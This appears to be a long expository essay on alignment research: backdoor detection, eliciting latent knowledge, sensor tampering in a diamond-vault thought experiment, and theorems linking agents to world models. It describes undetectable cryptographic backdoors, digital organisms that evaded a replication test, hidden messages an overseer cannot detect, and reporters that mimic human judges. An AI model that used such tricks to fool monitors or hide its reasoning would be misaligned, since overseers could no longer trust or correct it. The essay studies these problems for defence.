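Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. They had more trouble with the physics questions in their experiments, where honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. A dishonest debater also doesn't need to know where the error is. It can keep choosing claims that would probably be true if its answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if its answer were wrong. After enough of these, it will probably have assumed something false that supports its answer.

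The argument exploits the flaw by the counterfactual test, since it would fail without the false step. But whoever chose the argument never computed which step was false, so selection can depend on a flaw that nobody has located. This case is less damaging to the owner's hopes than the Fermat case, because both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and a truthful reporter attached to either could say so.

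### Detecting a planted backdoor

ARC has also studied backdoor detection, a version of the problem precise enough for proofs. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger, and almost normally elsewhere. On the trigger, the model's answer comes from the planted change instead of its usual mechanism. To catch this, a defender has to determine which of the two produced the answer to a given input.

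Christiano, Hilton and colleagues turn this question into a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker chooses a function *f* that answers 0 or 1. An input, called the trigger, is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses a second function *f\** that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, can inspect the function's full description, and must say which pair it was given.

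A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if *ε* is small enough. The defender trains new models on small samples of the function's outputs and flags the given input if most of the models disagree with the function on it. Most small samples contain no input on which *f* and *f\** differ, so the new models tend to reproduce *f*. The defender's chance of winning approaches 1 exactly when *ε* becomes small compared with 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s.

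For a defender with limited time, the result depends on the kind of function, and decision trees are an encouraging case. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and gives the answer stored at the leaf where the path ends. Suppose a tree has at most 1,024 leaves and the attacker may change the output on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. Each question on a path halves the share of inputs that follow it. For the change to be this rare, the trigger's paths through the two trees must have at least 60 questions in total, so at least one path has 30 or more. In the original tree, a random input takes such a long path less than one time in a million. A defender who raises the alarm at 30 questions will therefore almost always be right.

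This defense works by examining how the tree reached its answer, and it needs no second model for comparison. So tracing a mechanism can be a practical way to detect a change that barely shows in the outputs.

However, under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the functions can be any circuits of reasonable size. The attacker starts with a program whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. The backdoored program uses a damaged key that works on every input except the trigger, and has the wrong answer for the trigger written into its code. The attacker scrambles both programs with a method that makes any two programs with identical behavior look alike.

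The proof compares the original and backdoored programs with a third program, which uses the damaged key but has the right answer for the trigger written in. The third program behaves identically to the original, so the defender can't tell them apart once they are scrambled. The third program differs from the backdoored one only in the answer written in for the trigger, and without the full key the right answer looks random. So the defender can't tell the original from the backdoored program either.

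This result doesn't refute the conjecture that an efficient test always exists, because each backdoored program has a simple one, which is to compare the input with the trigger. But the defender can't find that test by studying the program.

The result is also a worst case that requires an attacker with advanced cryptography. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise, but points out that trained networks are already hard for people to understand. ARC also suggests a possible way around the result. A defender with the attacker's secret key could easily spot the backdoor, and developers who watch a model being trained may have similarly useful information about how it came to work as it does.

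### ARC's program in 2025 and 2026

ARC has since built its plans around that idea, although mechanistic anomaly detection is no longer central to them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a shift in 2025 toward the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random trials will probably miss it. ARC wants to estimate the rate of such failures from the network's weights instead, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

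*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account published by ARC, reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network on random inputs. It is more efficient than sampling, at least on average over networks with random weights. Trained networks are not random, so ARC also needs a way to identify the structure that training adds. It plans to record that structure as it appears during training, because in the worst case nobody could extract it from the finished network. According to the account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of this step.

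The same account lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner." It says that nobody has turned the hope behind the method into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and its author cannot say even roughly how the method would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic.

Matolcsi had reached a similar judgment earlier. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* introduces his posts on why he became skeptical after a little more than a year at ARC. One of his main examples is a simplified problem in which it is clear what counts as an anomaly. ARC wants to notice when a fast model it doesn't trust gives a different answer from a slow model it does trust, without running the slow one. He considers a slow model that plays chess by exhaustive search and a fast one that is a neural network. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine explaining why by matching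 parts of the network to parts of the search. If the simplified problem is already hopeless in such cases, he sees little reason to expect success on the general one.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the program as a bet that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, and a second bet that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the computation. He thinks the first is very likely true and the second is less likely than not. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He still expects explanations to help people train AI systems based on why an outcome looks good, not just whether it does. But ARC has done little work on this recently, because he thinks the main difficulty will probably be finding explanations at all.

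## Which part of the search holds the knowledge

A predictor may output the same reassuring picture for a safe diamond and a tampered camera without distinguishing the two. But the predictor is only one part of the planner, and a separate proposer put the plan forward. If the predictor didn't compute that the footage would mislead, the proposer or the process that trained it may have.

### Four kinds of search

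How much a proposer has to compute depends on how it gets its plans. Suppose again that the vault has 2⁴⁰ possible plans and that 2¹⁰ of them fake the camera feed convincingly. A random plan then has about a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so.

| Search | Where plans come from | What filters them | What could hold the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive enumeration | A counter that runs through every plan | The predictor's score | The predictor |
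| Random sampling | A random number generator | The predictor's score | The predictor |
| Trained proposer | A network that favors commands that scored well in training | The network's own preferences, then the predictor's score | The predictor or the proposer |
| Trial in the real world | Random changes to plans that worked before | Footage from the real camera | Possibly nothing |

A counter knows nothing about the plans it lists, so if the predictor didn't compute the tampering, no part of that planner did.

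A random sampler contains just as little knowledge, but it is less likely to find a rare plan. If it draws only a thousand plans, it has about one chance in a million of drawing a convincing fake. A planner that tests a thousand plans a night and regularly finds fakes is therefore not drawing its plans at random.

Suppose that one in 1,024 of a trained proposer's plans is a convincing fake. Drawing plans at random would produce one in 2³⁰, so the proposer supplies 20 of the 30 bits of selection and the predictor's score supplies the other ten. The proposer therefore does most of the selecting, but this doesn't show that it represents what its plans do, because a memorized list of commands could supply the same 20 bits.

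### Tampering on purpose

Some proposers clearly do know what their plan exploits, such as a human operator who hacks a camera. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around flaw 9. Someone watching thinks of flaws 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody tampered. The operator knows about the tampering because they started with the effect they wanted and an idea for producing it.

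The proposer may hold information about a plan that is as hard to recover from the plan alone as the text of an encrypted message. A reporter attached to the proposer might therefore be able to answer a question that one attached to the predictor could not.

In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano builds a two-step proposal on this possibility. Designers would first harden the sensors until even a generally competent proposer couldn't tamper with them without specifically trying to. They would then argue that a proposer that does tamper must be able to tell its tampering plans from its honest ones, even if the predictor can't.

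Suppose that after hardening, one in 10¹⁸ random plans is a convincing fake, compared with one in a million plans from a proposer that is only good at operating the building. If another proposer produced convincing fakes one night in ten, neither luck nor general competence would explain that rate. The hope is that the explanation would involve something inside the proposer that marks those plans as tampering.

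Christiano expects both steps to be difficult and regards the second as the main obstacle. If a predictor can predict success without distinguishing the mechanisms behind it, a proposer might propose successful plans without distinguishing them either. For example, one rhythm of current might lock the clamp that holds the diamond when the wiring is cool, but freeze the camera when the wiring is warm. Training on scores would reward the rhythm in both cases. The proposer would tamper far more often than chance, but it would use the same skill that protects the diamond, and it might never compute which of the two a given plan would do.

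A defender could fairly reply that these sensors weren't hard enough, since a general skill defeated them. But the first step then requires the designers to rule out every skill that serves both purposes, including skills they hadn't thought of.

Christiano is also hopeful because an undiscerning predictor doesn't necessarily lead to an undiscerning proposer. His Fermat test example doesn't easily carry over to proposers. One likely reason is that a program designed to produce composite numbers that pass the test would probably build them from their factors, and would then have proof that they aren't prime.

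### A plan that builds an outside agent

However hard the sensors are to tamper with, a simple plan can always do it by building an outside agent to do the tampering. If specifying such a plan takes 50 bits, a random proposer will produce it about once in 10¹⁵ tries, and better cameras can't reduce that rate. This sets a lower limit on how often a planner tampers by accident, which the Alignment Research Center gives as a reason one might think the proposal is doomed.

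A plan to build an agent also moves the knowledge out of the planner. The proposer only has to get the agent built. The agent can work out later which cable to cut and what picture to show afterward.

Christiano doesn't consider this fatal. If the outside agent has to do something deliberate to tamper, some efficient procedure for recognizing the tampering exists, because the agent uses one. He thinks it plausible that the approach can handle outside agents if and only if it works without them. He is reluctant to give up on an approach because of such counterexamples, since other tactics can often deal with them. People could supervise a system's actions closely for signs that it was delegating the tampering, and friendly AI systems could build their own agents to defend the sensors.

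But the owner needs the recognition procedure before the plan begins, when the agent doesn't exist yet. If the predictor simulates the agent's decisions in detail, that simulation may already contain the procedure. The planner may not contain it at all, though, if the predictor predicts only that the agent will achieve its goals, as with the child AI.

### One lucky night

A planner that tampers successfully once may have been lucky. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that uses a fact about transistors, and physical principles people don't understand, to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look innocent to a person. They write that a human operator who carried out this attack would probably have chanced on it, and would be as surprised as anyone watching. They worry that a reporter trained to imitate a human operator's answers might treat the AI's deliberate attack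 as the same sort of accident and not mention it.

They add that luck isn't the best explanation for such an improbable event. The best explanation may be something worse, for instance that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

Suppose, for illustration, that the initial odds are a million to one against the operator understanding the attack, and 10,000 to one against an AI that understands it having taken over the controls. Suppose also that anyone who understands the attack succeeds on half of all nights, while someone pressing buttons at random succeeds on one night in 1,000. Each success then multiplies the odds of either kind of understanding, relative to luck, by 0.5 / 0.001 = 500.

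| Successes in a row | Luck | The operator understands | An AI has taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 0.05% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 1.0% | 95.2% |
| 3 | Less than 0.01% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

After one success, luck is still by far the best explanation. After three, luck is almost ruled out, yet the chance that the operator understands the attack is only about 1%. Repeated success shows that either the operator or the AI probably understands the attack, but not which, because the successes are equally likely in both cases. If random button presses worked only one night in a billion, the AI's understanding would be the most likely explanation after a single success, which is closer to the case in the note.

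These figures depend on counting the failures too, but a search usually returns only its top plan. If a planner tries 10,000 random plans and each has one chance in 1,000 of being a convincing fake, it will almost certainly find at least one, so a fake at the top of its list is no evidence that the proposer understood anything. To judge that, the owner would need to know what share of all the proposed plans were fakes.

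The successes also have to be independent. An operator who happened on the attack once and wrote down the button presses could repeat it every night without learning anything about transistors. A long run of successes is as likely from this habit as from understanding, so an engineer has to change the conditions to tell them apart. Suppose the vault gets new memory chips, on which the old button presses work only one night in 1,000 but the same physics allows a slightly different attack. If someone who understands the physics would succeed on four nights in ten, one success with the new chips favors understanding over habit by 400 to one.

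### Circuits that nobody designed

A habit of this kind can come from a search that tries things in the real world and keeps what works. Thompson's 1996 paper *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* describes a search that ran on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The task was to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire, and Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of it. A string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell did and which neighbors it connected to.

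A genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on natural selection, started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the string by how much the chip's average output voltage differed between the two kinds of tone. Strings with higher scores had more offspring, each with a few random changes. The search ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks because each trial lasted five seconds. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit seemed to do the task perfectly.

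Many people had thought such a circuit couldn't distinguish the two waves. It had no clock, and its cells respond within five billionths of a second, which is at most 1/20,000 of the shorter wave's period. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many as he could at constant values without affecting the circuit's behavior. That left 32 cells, several of which had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of these severely degraded the circuit, even though its value wasn't routed anywhere. He suspected that such cells influenced their neighbors through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

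Fixing a cell applies the counterfactual test to hardware. The score falls without the stray influence, so the circuit exploits it. But the genetic algorithm contained only strings of bits and their scores, and neither describes a stray influence between cells. The influence was a physical property of the circuit, like a bridge's resonant frequency, and not something the circuit represented. As Thompson put it, evolution doesn't "know" that the chip's designers meant its transistors to behave as logic gates.

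When he moved the final population to another region of the same chip, the previously best circuit scored about 7% lower. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The search adapted by testing its circuits again, without using a theory of what had changed.

A search that used a standard simulator of logic gates couldn't have found this circuit, because unconnected cells don't affect each other in such a simulator. Similarly, a planner that tests its plans only on a predictor can select only for things that affect the predictor's output, which makes the selection argument plausible for such a planner. A search that tests its plans in the world can exploit anything that affects the result, whether or not anyone has modeled it.

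*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports a case closer to sensor tampering. The search was supposed to connect ten transistors, without capacitors, into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, at 25 kilohertz. Oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, so the score also gave credit for a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators at the target frequency. But some other circuits scored well even though an oscilloscope showed they weren't oscillating stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough to pass for oscillation during the two-millisecond measurement. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

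The instrument therefore gave a good reading for a circuit that didn't do the job, much as the vault's camera shows a diamond that isn't there. By the counterfactual test, these circuits exploited the radio signals, because their scores would presumably have dropped if someone had switched off the computers. Yet the search had no information about radio, and the circuits didn't need to mark the signal as coming from outside.

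Other circuits depended on equally accidental features of the laboratory. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because it provided a path to zero volts. Others stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell conclude that a search like this may exploit any physical property that can influence a circuit's behavior. They argue that a search run in simulation can't do the same, because the experimenter has to decide in advance which features of the surroundings can affect the circuit.

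These cases satisfy the Dependence and Sensitivity premises, since the scores were high because of the radio signals and varied with them. But the physics of the laboratory caused that variation. If the laboratory counts as having computed the result, the owner would have to attach a reporter to the laboratory.

### Programs bred by their scores

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. The accounts show that a successful exploit may require keeping track of very little. They don't show how common such results are, because they were chosen from 90 submissions for being striking.

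| What people wanted | What the search found | What the winner had to track about the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A repaired sorting program | A program that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted | Nothing |
| A good player of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | A move so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed | Nothing |
| Brakes that stop an aircraft gently on a carrier | A force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero | Nothing |
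| Networks that learn which items are food and which are poison | A network that reversed its last result, because food and poison always alternated | The last reward |

The aircraft brakes example is a case of planner overfitting, with a faulty simulator in place of the predictor. The five-in-a-row player exploited a real weakness in its opponents. Its network received only the board position, so it had no information about their memory, but it didn't need any because the same sort of move won many matches.

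In another experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched target files. One candidate program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and all the other candidates. The others scored well because of a deletion they had no part in, so nobody could have discovered the reason for their scores by examining them.

The networks that faced food and poison did keep track of something, because eating was right on one turn and wrong on the next. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar result with digital organisms that followed a trail of nutrients. The organisms couldn't sense where the trail ended, but one evolved a step counter and stopped exactly there. Trial and error can therefore produce an internal variable, and selection can favor one when the winning behavior must change with the circumstances.

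An experiment by Charles Ofria shows the same exploit with and without such a variable. To keep his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, he measured each new mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. This required them to distinguish the test from ordinary life, so someone who examined them could in principle have found how they did it.

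Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, which should have made the two impossible to tell apart. Replication rates kept rising. The organisms now randomized whether they performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of getting through the test, and the survivors could replicate faster afterward, so these organisms defeated the test without detecting it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

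Examining the organisms might have revealed their original trick, but perhaps not the random strategy that replaced it. That strategy worked because of the test, but the organisms no longer needed a representation of the test to use it.

### Habits and the overseer

A policy trained by trial, like the one that learned to freeze the camera, can carry such results into a planner that no longer experiments. A common type of training step changes the policy's weights *θ* by

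Δ*θ* = *η* · *r* · ∇ log *π*(*a* | *o*),

where *π*(*a* | *o*) is the probability of taking action *a* after observing *o*, *r* is the score that followed, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely. The step makes a well-scoring action more likely in proportion to its score, and nothing in the formula refers to the reason for the score.

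Suppose the policy starts with one chance in 1,000 of sending the commands that freeze the camera, and each success raises the odds by 10%. After 100 successes, the policy sends them about 93% of the time. At most, it needs to represent that a robber is present, because the commands succeed only then.

As with the predictor's direct rules, more varied training would make a blind habit less likely. Theorems showing that a model of the world can be recovered from an agent's behavior also require the agent to succeed across many tasks or settings. Even with varied training, though, the policy might learn which commands work on which camera without learning what they do to it.

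A planner that uses this policy as its proposer therefore raises a problem for what Christiano calls informed oversight. An overseer is a person or system that judges an agent's actions and rewards it accordingly. Christiano thinks the overseer can do this safely only if it can find out whatever the agent knows about how good each action is. Otherwise the agent could use its extra knowledge to choose actions that only look good.

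Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the problem more formally. An agent *A* produces an action *y*, whose real value is *U*(*y*), and an overseer *B* assigns the reward *B*(*y*). If *B*(*y*) is as good an estimate of *U*(*y*) as *A* could make, then as far as *A* can tell, maximizing the reward is the same as maximizing the real value.

Even an overseer smarter than the agent may fall short of this, because the agent may have had thoughts the overseer didn't. For example, the overseer might want pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. The agent knows whether it hid a message, but the overseer can't tell by looking, so it has to give every picture the same reward. One attempted solution shows the overseer the agent's thought process as well as the picture, but then the overseer has to understand how the agent thinks. A commenter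 on the entry points out that there may be a short proof that a picture contains a message but no short proof that it doesn't. The overseer therefore has to get the agent to disclose evidence against its own work.

The policy that freezes the camera out of habit contains no such evidence. An overseer who learned everything the policy encodes about the commands would learn only that they are suited to nights with a robber, and would go on approving them. Arbital's condition could hold, since the policy may have no better estimate of the commands' value than the overseer has. The commands would still blind the camera, because training selected them for doing so.

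To catch this, the overseer would have to look at the training as well as the policy. If the trials ran in a simulated building, the simulator tracked the camera every night, and engineers who saved its records could check the nights that did most to strengthen the habit. In a real building, the engineers may have only the footage and the scores. The footage looked fine on those nights, so someone would have had to go into the vault at the time and look at the pedestal.

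## What theorems about agents and world models prove

The policy that froze the camera out of habit had learned one response to one kind of night. Habit is a poorer explanation for an agent that succeeds at many different tasks in the same building. Several theorems show that, under their assumptions, anyone who knew how such an agent would act on every task could work out from its choices how its surroundings behave. These theorems come closest to proving the Representation premise, but they don't establish it for a particular harm in a particular plan.

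### The regulator that was supposed to be a model

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) was an early attempt at such a theorem. A regulator sees the state of a system and responds to it, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Conant and Ashby claimed that making a model is necessary because a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

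The proof shows something weaker, that the best and simplest regulator has one fixed response to each state. Suppose a robber comes on half of all nights and takes the diamond unless the doors are bolted. If the regulator tosses a coin on those nights to decide whether to bolt the doors, the diamond is taken on a quarter of all nights, and the outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If it always bolts the doors when a robber comes, the entropy is zero. In general, tossing a coin between responses with different outcomes spreads the outcomes out, so the regulator does better by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. If both responses have the same outcome, the simpler regulator uses only one.

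But the fixed response can be the same for every state. A planner that loops the camera feed every night keeps the picture perfectly steady, so by this standard it is a model of the room even though it ignores the room. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calls the original paper's title and summary the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of an internal model is broad enough to cover systems that use no model.

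Wentworth's repair makes the regulator's job harder by giving it only incomplete evidence about the system and requiring it to condense that evidence into a note before it learns which task it will face. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the shortest note that still allows the best response to each of them must preserve the probability of every state given the evidence. Suppose one body of evidence would make a robbery 20% likely and another would make it 60% likely. If both produced the same note, the regulator couldn't respond correctly in both cases to a task where calling the police is worthwhile only when a robbery is more than 40% likely.

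The regulator in the repaired theorem has something that can fairly be called a model, but it needs one only because it must handle a variety of tasks. A planner with a single score has only one task, so its note could contain just the name of the best plan.

### Bets that reveal causes

Later theorems use the agent's own choices in place of the note. One of them is easier to state with a *causal influence diagram* of the agent's situation, a graph of variables in which an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. The diagram contains chance variables that describe the surroundings, a decision, and a utility that measures how well the agent does. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

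Suppose an agent bets on whether the camera will show a diamond, and wins if it is right. In the diagram, arrows run to the picture from its source ("live" or "recording") and from the diamond's location. Arrows also run from the picture and the bet to the utility.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider agents that keep doing well when they know how someone has intervened on the chance variables. They prove that such an agent's best policies under all mixtures of these interventions determine the causal diagram and its probabilities for every variable that has a chain of arrows leading to the utility.

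The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose the picture shows a diamond with probability *p*, and engineers force an empty pedestal onto the screen on a fraction *q* of nights. The agent should bet on the diamond as long as (1 − *q*)*p* exceeds one half. If it switches to "empty" at *q* = 37.5%, then *p* must be 80%. The engineers can repeat the test while holding the source fixed.

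| Source of the picture | Agent switches at *q* = | Probability of a diamond on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 37.5% | 80% |
| Forced to live | 33.3% | 75% |
| Forced to recording | 50% | 100% |

We can infer from the bets that the source affects the picture. If nothing else affects both the source and the picture, we can also infer that the picture comes from a recording on 20% of nights, since 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%. An online post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, describes the general idea as working backward from the utility to its causes, then to their causes, and so on.

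The result covers only "almost all" diagrams, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable changes the spread of outcomes but not their average, so the best decision stays the same. If the agent falls slightly short of the best policy, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and weak causal links may be missing. The proof also excludes agents whose decisions affect utility by changing their surroundings, as the vault planner's do. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such agents.

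That extension brings the theorem closer to the vault example but doesn't cover every harm in it. No chain of arrows leads from the clinic that loses power to the picture, so an agent can adapt perfectly to every intervention without having learned anything about the clinic. A chain does lead from the diamond to the picture, because the diamond's location affects a live picture, so an agent this adaptable must have learned how the diamond affects the picture. But this is general knowledge about the building, and it doesn't imply that the agent worked out where the diamond would be under tonight's plan.

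### Nine tries at a lock

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. It assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

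What they recover from such an agent is a world model, meaning an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in one state leads to another. They prove that the estimate is off by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The proof again relies on the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose a certain current jams a lock 35% of the time. An engineer lets the agent press A and try to finish nine attempts with at most *r* jams, or press B and try to finish with more than *r*. A perfect agent presses B when *r* is 0, 1 or 2 and A when *r* is 3 or more, because the median number of jams in nine attempts is three. The engineer, who knows nothing about the lock, can infer from this switch that the current jams it between about 29% and 39% of the time. With 99 attempts, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

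Depth matters because longer sequences allow more attempts. For an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Depth *n* | If the true probability is 20% | If the true probability is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 19 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
| 101 | 6.0 | 0.47 |
| 1,001 | 1.9 | 0.15 |

Even at depth 1,001, the possible error for the rare event is larger than the event's probability, so an agent could meet the standard without having learned that a command freezes the camera once in a thousand tries. But for a command that freezes the camera every time, the formula gives an error of zero, because an agent that bet against the freeze would always fail. This favors the selection argument, since the tricks a planner exploits are likely to be reliable.

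At the other extreme, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent optimizing only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Even if it always chooses the best action, its choices place no useful limit on any of the probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were accurate on average.

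The theorem requires an agent that sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements and shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough. For agents that act at random, the new proof needs a *δ* below one half. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by acting at random, although its choices then give a less accurate estimate of that environment.

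### An agent that sees two cameras

The vault's planner sees pictures and is scored only on them. Suppose an agent in the same position sees the room through two cameras and becomes competent at every goal that concerns only what the cameras show. We could infer some events in the room from its choices, but not others.

| Event | What the two cameras show | Do the agent's choices reveal how likely it is? |
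|---|---|---|
| A command loops both feeds | Diamond on both | Yes, from its effect on the pictures |
| After a theft, a screen hides the pedestal from one camera | Diamond on one, empty pedestal on the other | Yes, from the disagreement |
| A robber takes the diamond while both feeds loop | Diamond on both | Only if the agent can restore the live feeds |
| A robber swaps the diamond for a replica that looks the same from every angle | Diamond on both | No |

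Imagine two buildings that differ only in whether the robber makes the swap. Any sequence of commands produces the same pictures in both, so every camera goal is equally achievable in both, and the same agent is the best possible one in each. That agent behaves the same whether or not the real diamond is there, so no algorithm can tell from its behavior which building it is in.

An agent can score well by looping the camera feeds without having information about the theft that the loop hides. Suppose a robber takes the diamond with 90% probability in one building and 10% in another. An agent that only has to keep a diamond on both screens leaves the feeds looping in either case, so we can't infer the probability of theft from its behavior. Now suppose an engineer asks it to press A to bet on an empty pedestal or B to bet on a diamond, and then restore the live feeds. A competent agent presses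 A in the first building and B in the second, so it needs information about the theft to do well on this goal.

The theorems allow goals about any state of the environment, including the real diamond, and an agent competent at goals about the real diamond would also reveal the swap. But the owner couldn't confirm that the agent achieved those goals without a way to see what happened to the diamond, which the owner lacks.

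### From many goals to one plan

The agents in these theorems show their knowledge by succeeding at many goals or under many interventions, while the planner has chosen one plan for one score. A single choice between A and B shows only whether a probability is above or below one threshold. If the planner picks the replay from all 2⁴⁰ plans, its choice implies more than a trillion comparisons, but each shows only that the other plan's predicted score was no higher. The replay ties with bolting the doors, and the tie doesn't show why either plan scored well.

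A defender of the selection argument could reply that the planner isn't limited to one score. Engineers could replace the score and use the same planner to find plans that darken the screen, or that restore a live picture of an empty pedestal. If it did well at all these tasks, they could learn a great deal from its choices about how commands affect the cameras.

This planner already has a predictor, so engineers could learn what Richens and colleagues' method would reveal by giving the predictor a list of commands and watching the predicted video. The theorems are more useful for an agent with no separate predictor, because the method needs only the agent's choices, not its weights. For either system, if the goals concern only the pictures, the method cannot reveal a harm that never affects any picture.

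### Recoverable from outside, unused inside

Suppose an agent is just a table that lists the right action for every goal and situation. In the test with the lock, ten of its entries matter, one for each value of *r* from 0 to 9. The first three contain B and the rest contain A. An engineer who reads all ten can work out roughly how often the lock jams. But when the agent faces one of these goals, it looks up only one entry, so the probability plays no part in its computation.

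Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. In the terms used earlier, the theorem supports the claim that a fact can be decoded from the agent's complete policy, but not that a variable representing the fact helps to cause tonight's choice.

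The defender can reasonably reply that such a table would be far too large. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no real network could store an answer for each. It would have to compress them, and the shortest way to get all ten answers about the lock right may be to keep an estimate of how often it jams. If an agent really is that general, it plausibly has an internal variable for this estimate. The theorem doesn't show that it does, because the theorem applies to the table as well as the network.

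Engineers could look for the variable by altering the network's internal state, as they could with the predictor. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with such research and point out the opposite risk, that behavior can understate what an agent knows. An agent that understands the lock but plans badly may fail the competence test, and then the recovery method isn't guaranteed to work.

### Belief as a causal diagram

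The theorems so far don't define what it means for an agent to know something. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal substitute, which it uses to state the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It uses two causal influence diagrams, one for how the world works and one for how the agent thinks it works. The agent's beliefs are the contents of the second diagram. Its honest answer to a question about a variable is the variable's most probable value under that diagram, given everything the agent observes.

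Honesty can therefore differ from truth. In one of the paper's examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he repeats one of their mistakes, his call is honest but false. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. His call is also honest, because it follows from his mistaken diagram.

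Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it chooses the best policy under every intervention. They use Richens and Everitt's theorem to argue that as an agent approaches this ideal, its diagram approaches the real one. If its observations also determine the answer to a question, beyond some level of capability its honest answers are exactly the true ones. One might therefore hope to get honesty by rewarding true answers.

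Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result formalizes the human simulator problem. In their example, people label computer code as correct or incorrect, and every label in training is right. An agent that predicts people's labels can be perfect throughout training and still give false answers about code whose faults are too subtle for people to notice. A training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that it might produce any agent that does perfectly in training, may therefore produce this one. Friedl and colleagues call this agent an evaluation simulator because the judge who rewards its answers need not be a person.

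The theorem proves that the bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internals, which might favor the honest agent over one that behaves identically in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on such feedback. But if the judge makes predictable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent copies them.

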